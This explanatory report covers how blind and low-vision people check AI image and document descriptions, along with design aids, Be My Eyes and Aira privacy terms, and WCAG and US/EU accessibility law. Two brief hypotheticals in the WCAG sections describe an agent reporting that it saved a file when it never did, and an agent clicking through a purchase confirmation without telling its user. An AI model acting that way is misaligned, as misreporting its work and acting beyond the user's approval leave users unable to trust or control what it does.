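Switching between applications adds effort. Someone comparing two answers by ear has to remember the first while hearing the second, whereas a sighted person can place them side by side. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study wanted Be My AI to save its answers for comparison. *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) found a similar problem in programming. It followed 16 screen reader users who worked with GitHub Copilot for two weeks. Copilot helped them program, but they had trouble managing its several views and keeping track of what was happening.

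Checking can also expose private information, because each additional app or person may see the document. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study wanted AI to read the amount due on a utility bill without showing it the account number. The participant asked their father where to point the camera. This kept the number from the app but required help from someone who could see it. Because the bill always had the same layout, the participant could reuse the camera position later.

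*I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "accessibility tax" for the money disabled people spend, the checking they do and the personal data they disclose when they use AI. For blind people, the spending can include fees for a human interpreter through Aira. The researchers held focus groups with 20 people who had various disabilities, so the results aren't specific to blindness. Many participants kept using AI despite their doubts because they needed it.

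Getting help from people can be socially difficult too. Some participants in Tang and colleagues' study hesitated to call a volunteer after putting effort into questioning an AI, because they would have to start again with a stranger. One woman found that some helpers assumed she couldn't do things and described everything when she wanted one small fact. Another would feel strange asking her phone what drink she had in front of her when people at the table could tell her. But AI can also reduce the need for human help. One man called volunteers far less often after he started using Be My AI, and saved them for more specific questions.

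Finally, people give up tasks when they can't check the AI's output. Alharbi and colleagues' participants avoided using AI to find dropped objects or look for stains on clothes, and some participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* became discouraged from using it for technical support. Counts of AI errors don't include the loss to someone who leaves a shirt in the wardrobe because they can't trust any app to check it for stains.

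### How stakes decide whether people check

Tang and colleagues found that people generally looked for an answer that was "good enough". That standard depended on the possible consequences, whether a mistake could be undone, how much time they had, and the mental and social effort of checking. A man choosing photos to share online didn't mind if AI confused two kinds of tree, as long as he could tell scenery from people. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants double-checks medicine but doesn't care whether a can contains Coke or Pepsi.

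This reasoning can be written as a simple rule. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the loss that the user would avoid, and C is the cost of checking. A sighted person who glances at a can has a high d and a C close to zero, so even trivial errors are worth catching. If a blind person needs six minutes to find the barcode, the same rule favours drinking whatever is in the can. Two equally careful people will therefore leave different numbers of errors unchecked.

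The rule is hard to apply because a model's wording gives little indication of p, and L may be unclear until later. One of Tang and colleagues' participants was about to microwave macaroni and cheese when he realised that Seeing AI had identified it as a hot pie. A pie and a packet of pasta need different cooking, so an error can matter even with an ordinary meal that hardly seems to need checking.

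The stakes also don't fully explain when people check. Hong and Kacorri asked 12 participants about each assistive camera app they used regularly, which gave 20 combinations of person and app. In nine of these, the person never verified the output. One participant said that if Seeing AI identifies a five-dollar bill, "I believe it". Yet when asked when errors mattered most, participants often mentioned money, along with bills and expiry dates. A long run of apparently correct answers may influence checking more than the stakes do, although people who never check can't know how many of those answers were correct.

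In the survey that Hanuschock and Silverman analysed, about one in five blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions reported harm from a mistake in them.

### Low-vision users

People with low vision can sometimes check by eye. Many legally blind people have some useful sight, and the four in Hong and Kacorri's study mostly looked at their photos to judge the quality. One of them used her remaining vision and the texture of the products to judge the app's labels. But she also told the researchers that in her everyday use of Seeing AI, she wouldn't know if it was wrong.

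Her two remarks are compatible. A person with low vision may be able to see the colour of a can held close to the face, or notice that a chart hasn't appeared, but not read a dose on a curved bottle. With a magnifier they can read more, but only a small area at a time. Little is known about how well checking partly by sight works, because few participants in these studies could have done it.

| Study | Participants | Their vision |
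|---|---|---|
| Alharbi and colleagues | 26 | 25 blind, 1 with low vision |
| Hong and Kacorri | 12 | 3 totally blind, 5 with light perception, 4 legally blind |
| Tang and colleagues | 20 | All legally blind screen reader users, with magnifier users excluded |
| Perera and colleagues | 12 | 11 totally blind, 1 legally blind |
| Sakib and colleagues | 6 | Blind or low vision, using mainly a screen reader instead of magnification |
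| Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues | 11 | 4 totally blind, 7 legally blind |

Even these categories don't show who could check by eye. One man in Tang and colleagues' study had vision of about 20/350 in one eye, meaning he had to be 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees from 350 feet. He qualified for the study because he used a screen reader without magnification. In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study, seven of the 11 participants described themselves as legally but not totally blind, but the figures for the length of Be My AI conversations combine all 11.

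Hong and Kacorri's detection rate also covers the whole group, and a separate figure for four people would mean little. Partial sight probably helps people catch obvious errors, but it could also lead them to stop checking too early. Someone who hears "Coca-Cola" and sees a red can might accept the answer, even though many other drinks come in red cans.

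## Which designs make checking easier?

A blind user who suspects that an AI answer is wrong still has to find the right one. Comparing several descriptions, wording answers cautiously and exploring an image by touch mainly help users suspect an error. Camera guidance can prevent an error, and a sighted person can supply the correct answer. The main experiments on these designs measured suspicion and trust, not how often people acted on wrong answers. The closest evidence about action comes from Morae, the AI agent that pauses to ask for preferences. Its users ended up with more choices that suited them.

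### Several descriptions of one image

Many blind people already run a photo through two or three apps and compare the results. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, present a prototype that does this automatically. It sends an image and a question three times each to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another model then splits the nine descriptions into single facts and groups those about the same thing. The user can get the result in three formats:

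- The list contains all nine descriptions in full.
- The variation-aware description merges them into one text and joins conflicting details with "or", as in a coffee table with a marble or glass or wood top.
- The variation summary sorts the facts into agreements, disagreements and details that only one model mentioned.

The user can also hear how much support each detail has. Five of the nine descriptions mentioned marble, three mentioned glass and one mentioned wood. The prototype can give this as a percentage (56% for marble), in words ("moderately supported") or broken down by model. The percentage is the share of descriptions that agree, not the probability that the table is marble. All three mentions of glass came from Claude, so they aren't independent evidence.

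Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested the formats, nine totally blind and six with some perception of light. The researchers chose nine images likely to produce unreliable claims, such as maps, poor photos and images that raised questions of taste. For each image, a participant received a single description, the list, or the merged description with the summary, and had up to four minutes to point out anything incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion. Each person used each version on three images, so every column below covers 45 attempts.

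| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged version as with a single description. About one flag in five was a false alarm with the single description or the list, compared with one in eight with the merged version, excluding opinions and irrelevant remarks.

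The 4.9 figure probably overstates how much better people became at catching errors. Nine descriptions usually contain more errors than one, so participants had more to find, and someone who heard a single description would never have encountered some of those errors. The counts also leave out the errors that participants missed.

When people had only one description, they had little basis for judging it, and more than half of their flags concerned missing details. One participant thought the description of a chart about Taylor Swift's albums was very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. When people had several descriptions, about 95% of their flags pointed to an inconsistency. Inconsistencies could also mislead people. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some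 of the models' descriptions included the country.

A disagreement between models can also suggest a test. When the models gave different shapes for a medicine bottle, one participant said that he could tell the shape if he were holding it, and would then distrust the model that got it wrong. Without a test like this, the user knows to be cautious but can't tell which model, if any, is right.

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 liked the summary best. Thirteen found the list too much to take in, because a listener has to remember each description while hearing the next. Participants also tried the prototype on 18 of their own images, 14 of them for high-stakes purposes such as healthcare or checking the path of a tornado. But all nine test images were difficult, so the study didn't test whether the prototype would also make people doubt a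 good description.

### When agreement misleads

Some users are reassured when several answers agree. One participant in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study would ask about a colour a couple of times to make sure. This helps less if the answers tend to be wrong in the same way.

Suppose two tools each misread 10% of labels. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of labels. But a blurred photo can cause both to fail. If the second tool misreads 60% of the labels that the first misreads, both are wrong on 10% × 60% = 6% of labels. The table assumes that when both tools are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

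| | Independent errors | Errors that share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| Only one wrong, so the user hears a disagreement | 18% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Chance that an answer is wrong when the tools agree | 1.2% | 6.5% |

The second tool catches only four of every ten errors the first one makes, instead of nine. A matching answer therefore lowers the risk of error from 10% to 6.5%, not to 1.2%.

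Comparing two tools warns the user of an error only if their answers differ, and tests on written questions suggest that wrong answers often match. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but someone who asked all 15 would not have known which one to believe. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

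*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes. So as models improve, comparing their answers may become less useful for catching the errors that remain.

Asking one model repeatedly has a similar weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models from two companies on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong. When models from both companies chose the same wrong answer, they tended to do so with high confidence. The sample is small, and at least one of the comparisons was not statistically significant.

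These three studies used text, and a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. A photo of a package allows many more, so two mistaken models could more easily give different answers. But models also favour popular brands, which could lead them to the same mistake. In Garg and colleagues' test, a majority vote would have identified the pack of Sprite Zero as Pepsi Zero.

### Cautious wording and confidence scores

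An app could also state its level of confidence. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) ran an early experiment on this, reported in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*. They first watched six blind people read 14 Twitter posts with automatic captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. They warned all the participants that captions could be wrong and explained the phrases that expressed doubt.

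Participants still tended to believe the captions. In one post, Hillary Clinton urged readers to disprove the claim that "our best days are behind us". The caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, with a warning that the software was "not really confident". The photo actually showed Clinton walking onto a stage. One woman rated her trust in captions at only 50% and said she normally checked pictures with her daughter before sharing them. Yet she said she would probably have shared this one as a photo of a skateboarder, and suggested it would make more sense if the man were old.

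The researchers then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users. Each person read ten posts with captions in one of four styles:

| | Emphasis on being right | Emphasis on being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "I'm really confident" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong" |
| Numbers | "There's an 80% chance" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong" |

Emphasising the chance of error made people less trusting of captions that didn't fit the post. Average trust in those captions was 1.8 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the positive wording. There was no significant difference between words and numbers. The style also didn't affect how much people trusted the captioning system as a whole.

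The negative wording had no significant effect on trust when a caption fitted its post, even though some of those captions were wrong. One described two otters as a swimming bear, under a post about wildlife photos. So the wording helped people act on a suspicion the context had already raised, but did not help them detect a plausible error. A wrong dose on a medicine label is usually plausible too. The experiment measured trust and perceived usefulness, not whether people shared the wrong picture.

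A confidence figure helps only if it matches how often the system is right. The captioning software gave a 98% chance that one photo showed a horse on a green field, but the photo showed an alligator on a golf course. NVDA's developers put the words "Could be" before every AI description. This reminded users that errors happen, but because the warning was always the same, they couldn't use it to decide which descriptions to doubt.

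A single score for a whole paragraph doesn't show users where the error is either. One participant in Sakib and colleagues' study said that a hallucination destroys trust in the entire description because the user can't easily tell which part is real. Chen and colleagues attached their indicators to individual details, but participants disagreed about the best form. Five preferred hearing which models supported a detail, four preferred percentages, two preferred words, and four wanted no indicator because the text sounded more natural without one.

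*Believing without Seeing* (2025) proposes quality scores for the explanations that vision-language models give. The researchers tested the scores with people from an online panel and left extensive testing with blind and low-vision people for later. They warn that users might rely too much on the scores.

### Declining to answer and guiding the camera

An app can also decline to answer when a photo doesn't show enough, although models often fail to do this. When an app answers "Don't know", as the one in Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment sometimes did, the user doesn't have to detect a wrong name.

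The drawback of abstention is that the app will also refuse some questions it would have answered correctly. Suppose it would get 25 of 100 photos wrong. If it declines 20 of those 25 and 15 of the other 75, it gives 65 answers, of which five (8%) are wrong, and the user has to retake or give up on 35 photos. People differ on whether that is worthwhile. One of MacLeod and colleagues' participants preferred more information, even if it could be wrong, so that he could decide whether to trust it, while another would have felt more confident with less information, as long as it was reliable.

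A refusal is more useful if it explains how to fix the photo. On 1 October 2026, Google began releasing Guided Vision, a feature of Gemini Live on Android phones. It describes what the camera sees and can ask the user to pan right, tilt down or step back (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*). If the user asks for an expiry date that is outside the picture, Gemini should give spoken directions towards it. Google warns against using the feature to navigate or detect obstacles (InternetUA, 2026, *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру*).

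Guided Frame, a feature of Google's camera app, directs the user with speech and vibration, then takes the photo automatically once the subject is in the frame, according to Google's help page.

Garg and colleagues found that bad framing alone cut GPT-4.1's accuracy on product photos from 98.5% to 84%, which suggests that perfect guidance could close most of that gap. Real guidance will achieve less, because the model has to recognise what is missing from the picture. Neither Keverenge nor InternetUA reports any test of whether Guided Vision reduces wrong answers.

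### References to the source

An AI answer about a document can point to the passage or figure it came from. This saves the user from searching the whole document by ear, but only if the reference leads to something they can read and trust.

The prototype in *Beyond Alternative Text* shows how a reference for checking answers can fall short. A university or publisher first runs a scientific PDF through a large AI model, which describes every figure and table and records individual numbers with the pages they came from. When a student later asks a question on an ordinary laptop, the software searches these records and a small model writes an answer from them. The student can open the records used, but the large model wrote those too.

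An answer can be wrong because the large model misread a chart, the search missed the relevant record, or the small model misstated what the record contains. A student who opens the record can catch the small model's mistake. But if the large model read a bar as 40 instead of 60, the record also contains 40, so the reference seems to confirm the error. The software checks that the files agree with one another, which won't catch a wrong value that appears in all of them.

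Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer, who built the prototype, say that its references "do not establish that an answer is correct". In the example they inspected, the links led to the AI's descriptions instead of an exact place in the original figure. The records also contain the large model's confidence values, which nobody has shown to match its accuracy. In a test with two documents, the four local models gave some wrong or incomplete answers and sometimes ran out of time.

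References work better for ordinary text. If an answer about a lease links to the clause, the tenant can listen to the original words, provided the text layer is correct.

### Exploring an image in layers

A user can explore an image by touch and ask for more detail about each part, instead of hearing one caption. This makes it easier to notice objects that don't belong together. Chen and colleagues cite an example from earlier research, an accordion in a kitchen. The accordion is easier to doubt when the user finds it beside a sink.

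*Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), citing earlier work, reports that ImageExplorer, a system of this kind, made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than captions did. But AI also generates the layers. If it labels a bottle of cleaner as shampoo, touching the bottle on the screen gives the same wrong label. Users can find inconsistencies this way, but they can't feel the real bottle to check the label.

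Exploration also depends on knowing what to ask. Kim and colleagues had ten blind and low-vision people ask an AI assistant about 3D computer models and then rebuild the models in clay. A sighted researcher played the assistant, reading from a prepared script, so that AI hallucinations wouldn't affect the test. Participants got a good general impression of the models but often couldn't specify a change, because they needed to know about features they hadn't thought to ask about. A 3D print would let them feel those features.

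### Asking a person

Be My Eyes connects users to volunteers by live video. Hadley, an organisation that teaches people with vision loss, lists the app as free. In March, Be My Eyes (2026) announced that it had more than 1 million blind and low-vision users and over 10 million volunteers. Users of Meta's AI glasses can call a volunteer without holding up a phone. According to Meta's *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses*, volunteers can't zoom in on the glasses' video but can take a picture and enlarge it, which matters for small print.

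Be My Eyes' privacy terms limit what people can safely check. The company promotes the app for reading labels, but its *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since September, advises users not to share information about their medicines or health, financial details, or mail that shows their address. The company records video calls and may license them to other organisations, including for training AI, and has already given videos to Microsoft for this purpose. It removes identifying data from the files and tries to exclude sensitive videos, but warns that a prescription or letter shown on camera may still be shared. Photos sent to Be My AI have more protection because the company lets no one train AI on them.

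Volunteers can also put users' privacy at risk. Double Tap's *Balancing Kindness and Privacy* discusses a small number who recorded calls with blind users and posted them on TikTok. Be My Eyes responded by having videos taken down, monitoring for more and educating volunteers.

In an interview with Hadley, Jenine Stanley of Aira recommended its trained interpreters for health and banking information. Aira's 2025 *Consumer Pricing* lists plans from $26 a month for 20 minutes to $1,160 for 880 minutes. The smallest plan costs $1.30 a minute, and the others cost between $1.32 and $1.53. Unused minutes expire at the end of the month, so someone on the smallest plan who makes only two three-minute checks in a month pays $13 for each.

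In April 2026 a user complained on the AppleVis forum that people could start, change or cancel an Aira subscription only by calling customer support (Williams, 2026, *AIRA rant*).

An undated copy of Aira's subscriptions page lists free calls in participating shops, three free calls for new users, and a free daily half-hour for job seekers. It also describes Access AI, a free feature that gives the user an AI description and then lets them ask a human interpreter to verify it. This may be the most direct way to check a doubtful description, because the interpreter receives the same image and the user doesn't have to start again in another app.

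Verification may expose the image to another company, though. Aira has an optional programme called Build AI, which shares users' calls with an AI company. When the programme launched, Aira said it would not share images and messages from Access AI, or calls containing medical or financial information. But Aira may share the images if someone in the programme asks an interpreter to verify an AI answer, according to its *Your Build AI Questions—Answered*. These statements conflict, so users who have joined can't be sure that a photo sent for checking will stay with Aira.

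According to the same page, the AI's messages may be read aloud during verification. The interpreter may therefore hear or read the AI's answer before forming their own, which could make them more likely to accept a plausible mistake. Aira could reduce that risk by having the interpreter describe the image first and then compare the two answers.

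## What do WCAG and the law require when AI produces the content?

WCAG applies the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the web page. For screen reader users, its main criteria require the page's code to convey what the page shows. A false statement therefore fails only if something on the page contradicts it. A chatbot's wrong answer usually passes for this reason, although a wrong description of a photograph on the page can fail.

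Many WCAG criteria use the phrase "programmatically determined". According to W3C's *Understanding SC 1.3.1 Info and Relationships (Level A)*, this means software can work something out from data the author supplied, in a form that browsers and assistive tools can present. If a blind user asks Gemini to name an unlabelled button, the page still fails, because the name came from the user's software.

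Seven success criteria cover most of the faults that change what a screen reader user hears.

| Success criterion and level | What the page must provide | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 Non-text Content (A) | A text alternative that serves the same purpose as the image | Whether there is any text, and whether it looks like a file name |
| 1.3.1 Info and Relationships (A) | Headings, table headers and other visible structure, in the code or in words | Whether form fields have names and header references lead to real cells |
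| 1.3.2 Meaningful Sequence (A) | A correct reading order, where order affects meaning | What the stored order is, but not whether it makes sense |
| 3.1.1 Language of Page (A) | A label for the page's main language | Whether the label is a valid language code |
| 3.1.2 Language of Parts (AA) | Labels for passages in other languages | Whether existing labels are valid |
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value (A) | A name and role for each control, and notice of changes in its state | Whether the name exists and the role and state are permitted values |
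| 4.1.3 Status Messages (AA) | Messages that a screen reader can announce without moving the user | Whether the code marks an area for announcements |

### Descriptions of images

Criterion 1.1.1 requires more than an accurate caption. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)* gives the example of a picture of the world used as a link on two websites. The alt text should be "International Travel" on a travel site and "International Campuses" on a university's site, so even a perfect description of the globe from an AI tool would be wrong on both.

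W3C suggests imagining the page with the picture replaced by its description. The page should still provide the same function and information. The American Foundation for the Blind's hypothetical caption, which describes a funeral as a party, fails this test.

A description can also fail when everything in it is true. In one failure that W3C documents, the long description of a street map of Olympic venues lists each venue and its sports but gives no addresses or distances, so the listener doesn't learn what the map shows. By the same standard, an AI description of a chart fails if it leaves out the main trend, even if every number is right.

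The procedure for detecting this failure is a single check that the description serves the same purpose or presents the same information. Software can't do this reliably. W3C's *SC1-1-1-long-text-alternative*, a test for long descriptions, is only semi-automatic. A second vision-language model could screen captions in bulk, but it might share the first model's mistakes.

Two further requirements matter for websites that generate alt text in bulk. A page fails if a picture changes and its alt text doesn't, so a shop that replaces a product photo has to update the alt text too. Alt text should also be in the language of the page, which means that accurate English alt text on a Nepali website doesn't meet the standard.

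For works of art and other content whose main purpose is a sensory experience, the criterion requires only that the text alternative identify the work. W3C encourages further description.

### Faulty text in documents

WCAG has no criterion that directly requires a PDF's stored characters to match the shapes on the page. Its closest provision defines text as characters that software can determine and that express something in human language. If a faulty font turns a paragraph into nonsense, the paragraph arguably no longer meets that definition, so it would be non-text content with no alternative and fail criterion 1.1.1.

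The same criterion should apply to a scan that shows "1.5 mg" but has "15 mg" in its text layer. The scan is a picture, and the text layer, its alternative, isn't equivalent to it. A font table that turns a 2 into a 5 is harder to classify, because the stored text still makes sense. These are interpretations, since W3C's explanation of 1.1.1 doesn't cover faulty text layers.

### Structure and reading order

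A page fails criterion 1.3.1 if its code misrepresents the relationships that the page shows. The automated rules that W3C lists for this criterion test much less. One checks that a form field has a non-empty name, so a field named "Field 7" passes. Another checks that a table cell's header reference leads to a cell in the same table. If an AI tool links a dose to the "evening" header when the page shows it under "morning", the reference passes that rule, but the table fails the criterion.

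A converted document can contain errors that WCAG 1.3.1 doesn't cover. When an older version of ChatGPT rebuilt the LaTeX Project's PDF, it put a table's headings over the wrong columns. Sighted readers and screen reader users would get the same wrong headings on the new page, because its code matches what it displays.

But the error matters if a publisher offers the new page as the accessible version of a PDF that doesn't conform. W3C defines such a version as one that provides "all of the same information and functionality in the same human language". The wrong headings would then break the conformance rules, as would ChatGPT's omission of the footnote. An auditor would have to compare the two documents to find either fault.

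W3C's *Understanding SC 1.3.2 Meaningful Sequence (Level A)* accepts any reading order that doesn't change the meaning. For example, a menu can come before or after an article. Order always matters in a table, so a dosage table fails if software reads it column by column. A person has to judge whether the order changes the meaning.

An AI summary can meet both criteria and still be false. For example, if a landlord's website shows a lease with one rule crossed out, 1.3.1 requires the website to convey the crossing-out in its code or in words. But an AI summary on the same website that presents the old rule as current still meets both criteria, because it is a single paragraph with no structure or order to convey.

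### Language

W3C's *Understanding SC 3.1.1* covers the label for a page's main language, and W3C's *Understanding SC 3.1.2 Language of Parts (Level AA)* extends the labeling requirement to phrases and passages.

Proper names, technical terms and borrowed words such as "rendezvous" need no language label. W3C generally treats a single foreign word as part of the surrounding language unless the change of language was clearly intended. That exception covers a chatbot teaching someone the Spanish word "once", so the chatbot should label the word as Spanish. It meets the requirement if the label is correct, even if it says that "once" means twelve instead of eleven.

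Auditors can't test this criterion just by listening. When a screen reader lists all the links on a page, it usually receives their names without the language labels, so it may mispronounce a link that the website labelled correctly. W3C doesn't treat this as a failure by the website and tells auditors to inspect the code.

### Buttons and announcements

WCAG 4.1.2 requires a control to have a name that software can find, and a false name can satisfy it. If an overlay mislabels a zoom button "Search", the button has a name and a role, but it fails 1.1.1, which requires an icon that works as a control to have a name that describes its purpose. An automated checker would probably pass the button on both criteria.

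The criterion is stricter about states. A checkbox fails if it looks ticked on screen while it is still marked "unchecked" in the code. But "unchecked" is a valid value, so a scanner that reads only the code would not normally flag it.

WCAG criterion 4.1.3 requires that screen readers be able to announce status messages. WCAG's definition of these, quoted in DAISY's *Status Messages*, includes information "on the success or results of an action", such as an agent's report that it has saved a file. That report meets the criterion if the screen reader can announce it, even if the agent never pressed Save. An accurate report fails if the screen reader never announces it.

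It is less clear whether a chatbot's answer counts as a status message. W3C's *Status Messages* counts "18 results returned" as a status message, but not the list of search results itself. By analogy, "Gemini has responded" is a status message and a long answer probably isn't. If so, a chatbot could conform by announcing that it has answered and leaving the user to find the answer, as Gemini did in Leporini and colleagues' evaluation.

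### Where WCAG stops

When someone photographs a pill bottle and asks a chatbot for the dose, WCAG applies to the chat page. Its buttons need names, and the headings and lists in the reply must be coded correctly. None of the seven criteria requires the dose to be right, just as none requires a newspaper article to be accurate.

WCAG 1.1.1 concerns the purpose an image serves on a page, and the chatbot's developer didn't choose this photo. Someone could still argue that the reply is a text alternative for the photo, since both appear in the conversation. A pharmacy's website would clearly fail 1.1.1 if it published the same wrong dose as the alt text of a product photo, even though the same model could write both sentences and the harm to the listener could be the same.

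WCAG also doesn't cover what an agent does. Criterion 3.3.4 (AA) requires pages that handle payments or legal commitments to let users reverse, check or confirm what they submit. A shop can meet this with a confirmation page. But if an agent clicks through that page without telling its user, it can order the wrong drink even though the shop's website conforms.

### PDF/UA and authoring tools

PDF/UA (ISO 14289), the international standard for accessible PDFs, requires tags in a logical order, alternatives for figures and a Unicode value for every character. The Unicode requirement would fix the academic papers whose fonts have no character table, but it is weaker against a table with wrong entries. Under the Matterhorn Protocol, the PDF Association's list of PDF/UA tests, software checks for characters with no Unicode value, so a font that maps R to A passes that check. The protocol leaves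 reading order to human judgement.

The closest thing to a rule on AI-written alt text is in the Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines (ATAG) 2.0, a 2015 W3C standard for software that people use to create web content. Under ATAG, a tool that automatically repairs missing text alternatives must not insert file names or generic words such as "image". It must also let the author accept, change or reject the suggested text. A platform that captions photos without showing the captions to the people who posted them doesn't give them that choice.

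ATAG gives the author a chance to review the text but doesn't require the review to be careful. A blind author may have no way to check a caption against their own photo. The US web rule requires WCAG, not ATAG, but the European standard EN 301 549 has its own requirements for authoring tools to help people produce accessible content.

### WCAG 3

The next version of the guidelines, WCAG 3, won't settle these questions soon because it "still has several years of work", according to the working draft of 10 September (W3C, 2026). The draft keeps the present standard for images, requiring text alternatives to convey "the equivalent purpose to the image". WCAG 3 is also due to incorporate some of ATAG.

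Besides testable requirements, the draft includes a new idea that could matter for AI, called assertions, in which an organisation publicly states that it followed a certain process. In one draft assertion, the organisation would state that content authors reviewed transcripts. It would have to publish the date of the review and who is making the assertion, and W3C recommends keeping examples of the errors that reviewers fixed.

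A similar assertion for images could show whether anyone had reviewed a website's AI-written alt text. The working draft doesn't include one, but it leaves out ideas that are still at the earliest stage. An assertion shows only that a review took place, and reviewers can miss errors.

W3C's Research Questions Task Force has been drafting a separate note on the accessibility of machine learning and generative AI. Such notes offer guidance but don't add success criteria.

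### Who has a legal duty, and from when?

WCAG becomes binding when a law or contract requires it. These are the main US and European rules as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must comply | Technical standard | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act | State and local governments with a population of 50,000 or more | WCAG 2.1 AA | 26 April 2027 |
| The same rule | Smaller governments and special districts | WCAG 2.1 AA | 26 April 2028 |
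| US health department's rule under Section 504 | Organisations it funds, with 15 or more employees | WCAG 2.1 AA | 11 May 2027 |
| The same rule | Organisations it funds, with fewer than 15 employees | WCAG 2.1 AA | 10 May 2028 |
| EU Web Accessibility Directive | Public-sector bodies | EN 301 549 | Already applies |
| European Accessibility Act | Businesses that supply certain products and services in the EU | EN 301 549, as one way to show conformity | Since 28 June 2025 |

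Each of the four US dates is a year later than the original. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the Title II dates in April, four days before the first would have taken effect. The health department also delayed its rule. The National Federation of the Blind sued both departments, and Deque's *NFB sues DOJ and HHS over deadline extensions* reports that the case is before a federal court in Maryland.

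The Department of Justice may also propose substantive changes to its rule before the new dates. It estimated that the delay would save governments about $2.8 billion over ten years, but couldn't estimate the cost to people waiting for accessible websites.

### The Title II rule and AI

The Title II rule covers web content and apps that governments provide "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so a city that licenses a chatbot or lets an AI tool write its alt text is still responsible for the result. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* that suppliers have to think about accessibility long before launch. A city can require this in its contracts, but its own duty to residents doesn't pass to the supplier.

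When the Department of Justice extended the dates, it found that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale", which leaves governments with more manual work. It also noted that governments were using AI to produce large amounts of content that might be inaccessible. In a 2024 survey it cites, 60% of respondents from US counties reported using generative AI at least monthly.

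The department treated both points as reasons to give governments more time. A member of Congress had told the department that AI repairs to science and mathematics materials need human oversight, but the extension doesn't require that oversight. The extension changes only the dates, so AI-written alt text has to meet the same criterion as any other alt text.

The department and W3C also disagree about W3C's explanatory pages. The department objects that these pages can change without notice and argues that they alter the requirements. W3C describes its techniques as examples that nobody has to follow. The Olympic map comes from one of these pages, but the words "equivalent purpose" are in the criterion itself, so a court could find, without relying on the examples, that a false description fails the criterion.

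People can sue under Title II for an order to fix a website and for legal fees. A government can defend itself by showing that compliance would impose an undue burden or fundamentally alter its service, but its head or a designee must put the reasons in writing. Adding an automated repair tool, known as an overlay, is a poor defence. According to Gullo, about a quarter of digital accessibility lawsuits in 2024 targeted websites with an overlay. This figure doesn't show that overlays attract lawsuits, because it doesn't account for how many websites use them.

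### Effective communication

Regardless of the deadline for meeting WCAG, the Title II regulations already require governments to communicate as effectively with disabled people, including blind residents, as with everyone else. Where necessary, governments must provide aids such as braille, accessible electronic documents or a qualified reader. They must do so in time and in a way that protects the person's privacy and independence.

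This duty depends on the result, so it can apply where WCAG doesn't. If a city's benefits chatbot gives everyone the wrong deadline, the error is probably not disability discrimination, because blind and sighted residents get equally bad information. But if the chatbot took the date from a PDF's faulty text layer, and sighted residents can see the right date in the PDF, the city communicated less effectively with blind residents.

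A city might also tell a blind resident to have an AI app read an inaccessible letter. The regulations accept any effective method of making printed material available, so they don't rule this out. But they require a qualified reader to read accurately, and it would be odd to accept less from software. The resident may also have to send private details to an outside company. The Department of Justice doesn't address this in its notice on the new dates.

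Private businesses fall under Title III of the same Act, which imposes a similar duty of effective communication. The Title II web rule doesn't apply to them, and the department has not adopted a technical web standard for Title III.

### Europe

The European Accessibility Act covers specified products and services, including computers, smartphones, e-books, consumer banking and online shops. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) notes that the Act applies to companies trading in the EU wherever they are based. The Act exempts very small businesses that provide services.

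EN 301 549 is the technical standard for the Act and for the directive on public-sector websites. V4.1.1, published on 2 September 2026, moves from WCAG 2.1 to WCAG 2.2 at Level AA for web pages, other documents and software. The National Disability Authority expects the European Commission to cite this version in the EU's Official Journal on 16 December. Once it is cited, organisations that meet it will have a "presumption of conformity" with both laws. Until then, V3.2.1 from 2021 remains in force.

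The present version, V3.2.1, is less useful to businesses than to public bodies. *EAA Vs. EN 301 549*, a guide that predates V4.1.1, points out that the EU has not harmonised the standard with the Accessibility Act, so a regulator doesn't have to presume that a bank meeting the standard complies with that law. The bank can still use V3.2.1 as evidence of its efforts. Even the new version will be only one way to show conformity.

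The National Disability Authority doesn't mention AI among the standard's main changes. An online shop that publishes AI-written descriptions therefore has the same duty as one that pays people to write them. The shop has this duty as the service provider, even if another company supplied the model.

The Act's list has no category for apps that describe users' own photographs. If an app sells subscriptions online, the Act's e-commerce rules may require the purchase process to be accessible, but they wouldn't make the app's makers responsible under the Act if the app misreads a dose.

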